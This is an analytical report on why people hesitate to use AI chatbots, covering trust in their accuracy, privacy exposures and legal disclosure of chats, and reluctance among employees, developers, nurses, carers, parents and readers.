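Many people trust chatbots more than the test results justify. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. DIGIT reports that about half of UK users told Which? they trust AI's information to a great or reasonable extent. That level of trust is easier to defend because it leaves room for doubt. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the Open Data Institute's warning that people tend to follow bad automated advice because they miss signs of error or assume the system is more reliable than they are.

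Some evidence also points to undue distrust. Participants in Warren's experiment rated medical answers lower than answers about gardening or physics, but were no better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. They therefore marked down the correct dose of labetalol as much as the dangerous one. The medical students without a language model show how much people can lose by not using good answers, though the experiment had assigned them to work without one.

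It is unclear whether over-trust or undue distrust is more common. In Warren's experiment, trust fell much further after wrong answers than it rose after right ones. This might suggest that over-trust is the larger problem, but part of the fall may itself be undue distrust, since half of the answers were wrong by design and a single error is a poor reason to dismiss a chatbot.

### Whether the doubts are out of date

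On one view, much of the hesitancy about accuracy comes from people judging chatbots by the weaker versions of a few years ago, and it leads them to worse information. The BBC measured a clear improvement in the six months to mid-2025, and by July 2026 chatbots did better than search engines even on questions designed to mislead them. Avoiding chatbots also doesn't necessarily mean avoiding AI errors. People who use Google or Bing instead will often see an AI summary first, and these summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's test. NPR also cites a study in which the linked sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries.

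Caution can be reasonable even if chatbots are rarely wrong. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone who can't recognise the other 5% has to doubt every answer when a mistake would be serious. Errors could become harder to catch as chatbots improve, because people have less reason to check when errors are rare, and the remaining errors may be subtler. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Bean's study, the models could identify the conditions, but the people using them mostly could not.

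For everyday questions, the evidence favours the first view. A wrong answer about a recipe or a football tournament does little harm, and a quick search will usually expose it. Caution is better justified for health, legal and financial decisions, but it doesn't have to mean avoiding chatbots. A patient who asks about labetalol can check the dose against the label on the box, but he has no similar way to check an answer about whether his chest pain is an emergency. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the clear emergencies it was tested on.

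## Security and privacy: what people reveal and what has leaked

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually can't tell what happens to the question afterward. The provider may use it for training or advertising, a fault or a confusing setting may make it public, an attacker may steal it, and a court or the police may obtain it.

Leaks and theft are security failures. A company can also train its models on a conversation or hand it over under a valid warrant. These are privacy issues, and a stronger password would not prevent them.

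### Training, advertising and trackers

Most chatbot services train their models on conversations unless the user opts out, according to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026). DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs its own chatbot service, so it benefits when people worry about this. Training on conversations is risky because a model can memorise a passage and repeat it to someone else. Removing the passage afterwards is nearly impossible without retraining the model, as *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* points out.

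Companies have different policies on using conversations for advertising. The same study describes Meta's announcement that it will use what people type or say to its AI to target advertisements on its social networks, except in the UK, the European Union and South Korea. Meta said it would exclude conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not share conversations with outside advertisers or sell data to them, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

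Information from conversations can also reach advertising companies by accident. Many websites run trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do. A tracker often reads the page title, which a chatbot usually bases on the user's question, so it may pick up something like "Anxiety symptoms and medication".

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. They typed in prepared questions and looked for the questions and titles in the data that each site sent out:

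- 21 sites sent conversation titles to trackers, including at least eight of the 17 that specialised in health, law or education.
- Nine sites sent users' questions word for word.
- Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or questions, 11 also sent the user's email address, so a tracking company could link the question to a person.

The study counted websites, and half of the websites may handle much more or much less than half of all conversations. The researchers also accepted every cookie request, so users who refuse cookies may reveal less. Still, the results support concerns about how companies treat what users type, even when a company did not intend to share it.

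Some users have sued. Bekos and colleagues cite complaints alleging that trackers on ChatGPT and Perplexity passed on the content of conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports another proposed class action, which alleges that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. These allegations are weaker evidence than the measurements.

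### Chats that strangers could read

Several large exposures began with a "share" button. When a user presses it, the chatbot copies the conversation to a separate web page, which anyone with the address can open without logging in. Search engines that find the address may list the page unless it includes an instruction not to list it.

In July 2026, Reddit users found that a simple Google search brought up shared conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency keys, names and addresses (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). According to The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines*, the pages apparently lacked the instruction that tells search engines not to list them.

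TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that at least 200 conversations were exposed, while The Decoder reports thousands. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many users were affected. Anthropic moved to block search engines from listing the pages, but many of the links still worked. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), the company said that a shared chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where search engines can find it.

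Other services have had similar problems. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* describes the largest of the search-engine cases. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai left its file storage open to the internet.

| Service | Date | What people could see | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
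| Meta AI | June 2025 | Chats, audio and images on a public feed | Unknown |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | Shared chats in Google | Almost 100,000 chats |
| Grok | August 2025 | Shared chats in search engines | Hundreds of thousands of chats |
| Claude | July 2026 | Shared chats and files in search engines | At least 200 chats |
| 302.ai | October 2026 | Stored files | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs with personal information |

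The figures count chats or files, so the number of people affected could be much smaller. OpenAI later removed the feature that had exposed ChatGPT conversations, but copies remained. The Washington Post's *How People Really Use ChatGPT, According to 47,000 Conversations Shared Online* (2025) drew on shared chats that the Internet Archive had preserved.

Claude's conversations are private by default, so people who had never pressed "share" had nothing exposed in July 2026. The 302.ai exposure is more worrying because it involved stored files, and users can't see whether a company has left its storage open. Researchers at the security news site Cybernews, who found the files, did not confirm any malicious access, though that doesn't rule it out.

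These cases give people more reason to doubt that providers are careful than to fear hackers. By July 2026 the share-link problem had affected ChatGPT and Grok, and according to Nolan it had affected Claude the year before.

### Theft

None of the exposures in the table required a break-in. An attacker could also get chats by breaking into a provider's servers, logging in with a stolen password or copying them from the user's browser.

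Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious browser extensions that took conversations from 10 AI platforms. Extensions are add-ons such as ad blockers, and many can read every page the user opens. A malicious one can therefore copy a chat as it appears on the screen, even if the provider's servers are secure. The user can remove the extension, but must first suspect that it is malicious.

Storing fewer chats limits what a thief can take from a provider or a user's account. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days, and Anthropic offers a similar "incognito" mode. Neither protects against a browser extension that reads the conversation as it happens.

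Theft is hard to measure because victims may never notice it, whereas anyone could find the shared chats with a search engine.

### Courts and police

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot conversations. The true number is probably higher, since police and lawyers don't have to present everything they obtain.

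Often the conversations came from people's own devices. A student in Missouri agreed to let police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had damaged cars in a car park. In another case, a 15-year-old boy was suing social media companies over his mental health. He had done nothing wrong, but the lawsuit gave the companies' lawyers access to his conversations with ChatGPT, which they put into the public record.

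A federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a financial executive's conversations with Claude lacked the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer usually have. The executive, Bradley Heppner, had asked about possible defences after learning that he was under investigation for fraud. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Some US lawyers now warn clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

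Authorities can also ask the provider for user data. OpenAI separates requests for content, meaning what users typed or received, from requests for other details, such as names and payment records. The figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, its equivalent report for late 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

| Period | Content requests | Other data requests | Emergency requests |
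|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Content requests rose more than elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, up from 17 a year earlier. These totals exclude US national security requests, which the company may report only as a range (0 to 249 for late 2025).

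Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the chance that any one user's chats will be disclosed in this way is tiny. But the risk is very uneven, and someone going through a bitter divorce or facing prosecution has much more reason to hold back than someone planning a holiday.

Deleting a conversation gives only partial protection. OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove deleted chats from their servers within 30 days in most cases, but a court can order a company to keep them. According to the law firm Blair & Kim, such an order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI covered deleted and temporary chats. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where legally possible and appropriate.

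OpenAI itself also reports some users to law enforcement. Software scans conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers pass on those that suggest an imminent and credible risk to others. In 2026 the company told the FBI about a Florida man who had described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to charges based on his messages to her and to ChatGPT. Such reports may protect people, and OpenAI has faced criticism for not reporting another user before a mass shooting. But users who expect nobody at the company to read their conversations may be mistaken.

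### What people tell chatbots

Many people are still willing to tell chatbots private things. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 1,287 UK adults about chatbots for sexual health. Participants rated how comfortable they would be disclosing 21 kinds of information, from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable). The average was 1.66 for demographic details such as age, 2.26 for sensitive health information and 2.56 for details that could identify them.

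All three averages are on the comfortable side of the scale. People were more comfortable revealing a symptom of an infection than their name, which suggests they cared more about whether a fact could be traced to them than about how intimate it was. In 41 follow-up interviews, many participants were uneasy about giving a name or phone number. One disliked the idea of having "all that information" linked to an email address.

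The email addresses in the tracker study are especially relevant because a person may describe symptoms freely in a conversation that feels anonymous, even though they had to register with an email address to start it.

The survey measured what people said they would be comfortable with, not what they disclosed. Most participants were in their twenties, and they were surveyed before ChatGPT appeared. The strongest predictor of comfort was a favourable attitude to sexual health chatbots. This link isn't surprising, since the attitude questions included whether people would trust a chatbot's information on their sexual health.

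*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* reports on interviews with 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about reproductive health. Fourteen were women and four were non-binary, and half lived in states that ban abortion. Twelve feared that companies would sell their data or use it for advertising, nine feared government access or surveillance, and four worried that their data would be used to train AI models.

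Even so, 15 of the 18 participants were comfortable with or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health in general, and 11 had disclosed personal information. But six of the nine participants in states with abortion bans said they would avoid asking a chatbot about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask.

People most often protected themselves by saying less. Fifteen had withheld something, such as their name or a detail about their health, but only three had changed the chatbot's privacy or security settings. One said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't". A survey would count her as a chatbot user without recording her reluctance to ask that question.

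Withholding a name protects people less than they may expect, because companies can still collect account details, IP addresses and device information, and a chatbot can infer some things the user has not mentioned.

In DuckDuckGo's August 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. The share was 43% among parents with children at home and 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts. The measure is broad, because keeping something from just one of these people was apparently enough, so someone who asked a chatbot about a rash and told her doctor but not her father would seem to count.

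### Why worried people still disclose

This is partly because people fear different listeners. The Malaysian men in the HIV focus groups often feared gossip among clinic staff, and one of the sexual health interviewees said people would not feel "that kind of shame because they're talking to a robot". A doctor's disapproval is also easier to picture than what a company might do with the data.

The benefit of disclosure is also immediate, while the harm is uncertain and usually comes later. Someone who gives her age and symptoms gets a more specific answer within seconds. The interviews about reproductive health support this explanation, because people who shared most things freely held back when they could imagine prosecution. The same paper cites interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support and tended to value their emotional disclosures less than financial information,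 whose misuse is easier to imagine.

Many people don't know what happens to their conversations with chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena those conversations. Some of the interviewees thought they could erase their data by asking the chatbot to delete it. Knowing more would not necessarily change what people do. DuckDuckGo reports that 58% are uncomfortable with training on their conversations, but it did not test whether people disclosed less after learning about it.

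Others know about the risks but see little point in acting. Of the 18 interviewees, 15 believed the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. If they are right, deletion achieves little, and people who have given up on controlling their data have little reason to withhold details that would get them a more useful answer.

Finally, studies of chatbot users leave out people who avoid chatbots because they are worried. Suppose that 40 out of 100 adults are very worried about privacy and 30 of them avoid chatbots for that reason, while the other 60 adults all use one. A study of users would include 70 people, only 10 of them very worried. Since all 10 use a chatbot anyway, worry would seem to make no difference, even though it stopped three-quarters of the very worried adults from using one.

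The DuckDuckGo figures on disclosure and the reproductive health interviews both leave out non-users. In Pew's survey, more than half of non-users called concern about their personal information a major reason for not using chatbots. Leaving these people out cannot explain everything, however, because privacy worry was also a weak predictor of intention to use chatbots in surveys that included people with little experience of them.

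The gap between how much people worry and what they do is probably smaller than it looks, because some worried people avoid chatbots altogether and others use them but avoid certain questions. Some gap remains, though no study has measured how much each explanation contributes.

### Whether better protection would raise use

If fear about data keeps people from using chatbots, better protection should lead some of them to start. A randomised trial could test this by offering the same chatbot to all participants, including people who don't already use one. For a random half, the chatbot would need no account, run no trackers and delete each conversation at the end. With participants' consent, researchers would record who started using it, who came back and which subjects they asked about.

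A third group should get the ordinary chatbot with a truthful but more reassuring description of its existing protections. If use rose as much in this group as in the group with stronger protection, the wording would explain the increase. This matters because reassurance without added protection could persuade people to reveal more while leaving them just as exposed.

The trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 20% to 25%. As with Pew's panel, the people who guard their data most closely might refuse to join.

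No published trial appears to have tested this. Participants in the study by Nadarzynski and colleagues suggested that chatbots should explain who can see users' data, but the researchers did not test whether such an explanation increased disclosure or use. Liao and colleagues found that messages about a cancer chatbot changed both privacy concern and intention to use it, but the privacy protection itself stayed the same.

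Changes that companies make anyway could provide weaker evidence. For example, Meta decided to use AI conversations for advertising in the United States but not in the UK. If the policy puts people off, use of Meta AI should have grown more slowly in the United States than in the UK after it took effect, relative to each country's earlier trend. Testing this would require Meta's usage records and ruling out other differences between the two countries, such as new features that arrived in one before the other.

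## Hesitancy at work, in the professions, at home and in reading

Patients and customers can usually avoid a chatbot without explaining themselves. Employees often can't, because a manager may expect them to use AI or forbid it. Nurses and parents have to consider other people's safety as well as their own, while readers risk almost nothing. If people in any of these settings would still be reluctant to use an AI that never made a mistake or leaked anything, the main cause is probably something other than accuracy or security.

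### Employees who have AI but don't use it

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Only 49% said their employer had integrated AI, so many non-users may have lacked AI tools at work rather than been hesitant to use them.

In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees and asked those whose employers make AI available why they don't use it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* compares the answers of non-users with those of infrequent users, who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year.

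| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |

Concern about data is one of the most common reasons for hesitancy, but it is about as common among people who sometimes use AI as among those who never do. Ethical objections and doubts about usefulness differ much more between the two groups. In surveys of intention to use chatbots, privacy worry was likewise common but only weakly linked to intention.

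None of these four reasons is about accuracy, but someone who stopped using AI because it made mistakes might say that it can't help with their work. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report that about a quarter of the non-users had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful. Since 39% doubted that AI could help, at least a third of the doubters did not report this experience. Some of them may have jobs in which AI is of little use, and Kemp notes that current AI is less likely to affect some occupations.

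O'Brien and Sanders also interviewed workers, two of whom had different reservations about AI, one about its accuracy and the other about her own skill. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic, but finds that AI invents information when she uses it for legal research. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides. "I don't need help because it took me time to hone up my skill," she said.

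Fear of losing a job seems to matter less. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) lists fear of being replaced among the reasons employees gave, but O'Brien and Sanders describe it as less common than the others. In the same survey, 18% of workers thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years.

### Employers' rules

Organisations can be hesitant too. An accounting firm that has promised to keep its clients' records confidential can no longer control who sees them if an accountant pastes them into a public chatbot. The firm might therefore ban chatbots, or allow only one whose provider has agreed by contract to protect the data.

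When the firm bans chatbots, the hesitancy is the firm's, and the accountant herself may be willing to use one. The firm has reason to be more cautious than she is, because she gains most of the convenience while the firm could lose the client and face a lawsuit. Better security could persuade the firm to lift its ban, but only if it could verify the provider's promises.

It is unclear how many employees such rules hold back, because Gallup's survey answer about "data privacy, security and compliance" covers both people who fear a leak and people who are only following their employer's rules.

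Unclear rules can make people hesitant to use AI even when it is allowed. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises a 2025 Google report on software development, which found that ambiguity about AI made developers afraid of overstepping. Kemp's figures fit this finding. Among employees with access to AI, 68% of those who strongly agreed that their employer had clear AI policies used AI frequently, compared with 47% of the rest.

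The gap was larger for support from managers, at 78% compared with 44%. The link between clear policies and use does not prove that the policies increase it. Employers that write them may also encourage AI in other ways, and people who use AI often have more reason to learn the rules. Still, employees who don't know whether they may paste a customer's email into a chatbot have a good reason not to, and their employer could settle the question without changing the AI.

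### Software developers and scientists

Software developers are the clearest example of people using AI heavily without trusting it. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI's code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The title of Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes the same pattern.

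The 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 covered trust. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work. These are the answers on trust from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026):

| Trust in AI's output | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
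| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. But the two surveys gave respondents different answers to choose from. A developer who trusts only code she has checked could have said in 2025 that she distrusted AI, yet she would count among the 87% in 2026. Trust may have risen, but these figures cannot show by how much. The share of respondents with a favourable attitude to AI tools hardly changed, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, after being above 70% in 2023 and 2024.

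The tasks developers use AI for suggest that ease of checking matters a great deal. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. A developer can test familiar code before anyone else sees it, but a mistake in a live system may affect thousands of customers at once. Employers may also forbid the use of AI tools on live systems, so the 20% doesn't measure developers' own caution alone.

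People who are learning something new have trouble spotting AI's mistakes. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of respondents named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Experienced developers, who should find mistakes most easily, typically distrust AI the most. They may have noticed more errors, or they may value skills that took them years to acquire.

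Accuracy doesn't explain all of developers' reluctance. Ardan Labs reports that 46% don't use AI for communication and don't plan to. A developer can check a short message to a colleague in seconds, and a clumsy one does little harm. Some may want their messages to sound like themselves, and others may find it quicker to write a message than to describe it to an AI. The published figures don't show how common each reason is.

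Frequent use seems to go with greater trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, though either could cause the other. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take the survey and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own channels. Developers who have stopped visiting the site because AI answers their questions are therefore probably under-represented.

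There is less evidence about scientists. In an April 2026 poll described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 28% of academic researchers and 40% of developers used AI agents daily. Agents carry out a series of steps on their own. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers may use them less because they worry about accuracy and don't have the productivity targets that companies set. But researchers may also have fewer tasks that suit an agent, and the ones who answer a programming site's poll are unlikely to be typical. Some scientists avoid AI because of its environmental impact, and better accuracy wouldn't persuade them to use it.

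### Nurses and family carers

Nurses have to consider whether a chatbot is safe for patients who may be very unwell. *Exploring Nurses’ Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Lialiou, Katsiroumpa and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 276 nurses in Greece about chatbots for mental health support and AI in general.

| Measure | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
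| Technical advantages of mental health chatbots | 1 to 5 | 1.76 |
| Personal advantages of mental health chatbots | 1 to 5 | 3.26 |
| Acceptance of AI in general | 0 to 10 | 5.15 |
| Fear of AI in general | 0 to 10 | 5.72 |

The paper concludes that nurses held moderately positive attitudes, but the first score doesn't fit that conclusion. Its average of 1.76 is far below the midpoint of 3, so most nurses saw few technical advantages in these chatbots. The other three scores are only slightly above their midpoints.

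The paper also says that nurses who saw more personal benefits tended to be more afraid of AI, but its own results show no such link (a correlation of 0.001). Greater fear did not always come with lower acceptance. Men scored about 1.6 points higher than women on acceptance and 0.8 points higher on fear, after adjustment for age and other factors, though only 51 men took part. Nurses who were worse off financially were more afraid. They may have more to lose if AI threatens their jobs, but the survey did not test this.

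These scores don't show whether nurses worried about wrong advice, leaked records or something else. Lialiou and colleagues suggest that concerns about patient safety and ethics may have influenced the answers. Professional identity is another plausible reason, because mental health nursing depends on relationships with patients. Nurses might also fear for their reputation, since patients think less of doctors who say they use AI.

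The team recruited nurses through social media groups and accepted only those who spent at least 30 minutes a day online, so the sample probably had more experience with technology than average. Most of the nurses had used mental health chatbots little or not at all in their work.

Family carers also make decisions that affect someone who is ill, usually without medical training. *Psychological and Contextual Factors of AI Acceptance Among Informal Caregivers* is a pilot study of 31 current or former carers of people with dementia. They provided an average of 74 hours of care a week. Their attitude to AI averaged 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly neutral.

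Carers' attitudes varied with how severe they thought the dementia was. The average attitude score was 3.06 among the nine carers who described a milder illness, 2.64 among the 13 who called it moderately severe, and 3.51 among the nine who called it severe or very severe. The researchers tentatively suggest that the middle group saw more risk than carers of people with milder symptoms, but did not yet need help as badly as the severe group.

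By contrast, people in the 2019 survey of imagined illnesses were least willing to use a chatbot when the illness was severe. They could choose a doctor instead, whereas a carer who needs help at three in the morning may have nobody to call. People who need help and have no alternative might therefore use a chatbot even if they doubt its accuracy.

This is only a hypothesis, because so few people took part. The researchers emailed 876 contacts and advertised elsewhere, but only 54 people opened or started the survey. A third of the final sample were no longer carers. The questions were also about AI in general, so a carer could have a favourable view of AI and still refuse to ask it about medication.

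### Parents and pretend play

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 10 US parents about a hypothetical chatbot that could play characters in a child's make-believe games. Five were broadly against their children using AI, two wanted to know more about how it worked, and three wanted to join in the play themselves.

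Human relationships were the most prominent concern. Nine parents feared that AI could weaken these relationships, particularly if a child became attached to it, and eight worried that it would compete with time spent with other people. One father thought a child would never learn to handle conflict from a robot that does "anything you say". Parents also worried that a chatbot would do the imagining that makes pretend play valuable.

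Parents still cared about security and privacy. In a questionnaire before the interviews, they rated seven possible problems with AI and were particularly concerned about excessive data collection and insufficient oversight. Seven parents said any such chatbot would need strong built-in safeguards. But safeguards were only a minimum requirement, and one mother said she would probably never fully trust AI.

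Some parents might worry even more about a perfectly accurate and secure chatbot, because the responsiveness that would make it a good playmate could also make a child more attached to it. A chatbot that invents a whole story whenever the child pauses leaves the child less to imagine, even though it may be technically impressive.

The parents saw benefits too. Seven thought AI could relieve some of the burden of parenting, and some considered it a better way than YouTube to keep a child busy. One thought it could help a child who found pretend play difficult, while another said he would feel guilty if AI did the playing for him. His concern was about being a good parent, and better answers from the chatbot would not address it.

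Ten interviews can't show how common these views are. Nine of the parents had a graduate or professional degree, and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000. They had no chatbot to try. The researchers showed them two storyboards based on known risks, which may have prompted some of their worries. Parents who have watched their child play with a real AI toy might be more or less worried.

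### Readers and human authorship

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested whether readers still prefer human work in playful stories, where accuracy and security hardly matter. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus journey in 99 styles. The researchers chose 30 of these, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the incident in each.

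The experiment ran between April and June 2025. Each of the 556 participants compared five pairs of texts and, from each pair, chose the text that better matched the intended style. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no labels, correct labels or reversed labels.

| Labels | Share of choices for the AI text |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed, so that the AI text appeared to be human | 61.5% |

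Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's version. Correct labels removed that preference, and reversed labels strengthened it. The 13.7-percentage-point gap between correct and reversed labels comes from what people believed about the author. Doubt about quality doesn't explain the gap well, because people could read the whole text and tended to choose the AI's version when they didn't know the source.

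The effect was modest, however. Even with correct labels, people chose the AI text almost half the time. Each pair had one human label and one AI label, and swapping them made one text less attractive and the other more attractive, so the effect of a label on a single text is probably smaller than 13.7 points.

Some of the effect may also come from prestige, because the human label named Queneau, a famous author, and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with more neutral labels, but they tested those only on AI models, which had favoured supposedly human texts even more strongly than people did. The experiment therefore can't fully separate human readers' preference for human writing from their regard for Queneau.

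This preference may be rational. A reader may value a poem about grief partly because someone felt the grief, and better AI writing would not supply that. But the participants were judging how well a text matched a style, and the author's identity should not affect that judgment. Authenticity may well matter more when people choose their own reading, which the experiment did not test.

### Cost, checking and choice

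The settings differ in who is harmed by an error, whether the person can check the output, and whether they have a choice about using AI. The table describes typical cases.

| Setting | Who bears the cost of an error | Can they check the output? | Is use voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | The employee, the employer and clients | Often, but it takes time | It depends on the employer |
| Software development | The developer at first, then customers | Usually, by testing the code | Partly, as some managers press for it |
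| Nursing | Mainly the patient | Only partly, if the patient uses the chatbot alone | It depends on the hospital or clinic |
| Family care | The relative and the carer | Only partly, without medical training | Usually |
| Children's play | Mainly the child | They can read the chats, but not foresee long-term effects | Yes, for the parent |
| Reading | Almost nobody | Yes, for style | Only if the reader knows the source |

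Distrust stops some parents from accepting AI but doesn't stop most developers, partly because developers can check AI's work more easily. A developer who doubts a piece of code can run it and often find out within minutes whether it works. A parent who doubts that AI is good for a child's friendships might have to wait years to find out, and could not undo any harm.

People may also be more cautious when someone else would suffer from a mistake. A father who asks a chatbot about his own cough might not let it talk to his four-year-old. None of the studies of nurses, carers and parents tested this by asking the same people about using a chatbot for themselves and for someone in their care, so the reluctance of these groups could equally come from a general dislike of AI.

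Usage figures can mislead about hesitancy when people have little choice over whether to use AI. Wccftech's *Stack Overflow survey reveals developers still use AI tools despite frustrations* reports that some developers use AI because their managers pressure them to. An employer's ban, on the other hand, would make willing employees look hesitant.

Pressure to use AI may also weaken the link between use and trust. After adjusting for other attitudes, Kelley and colleagues found that people who used generative AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of highly trusting its results compared with non-users. For people who used it both at work and personally, the odds ratio was 1.49, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.25. The lower ratio is consistent with some people using AI at work without choosing to, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

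Readers have the least control, because they can't avoid unlabelled AI writing. A label lets them choose whether to read it, but also changes how good they think the writing is.
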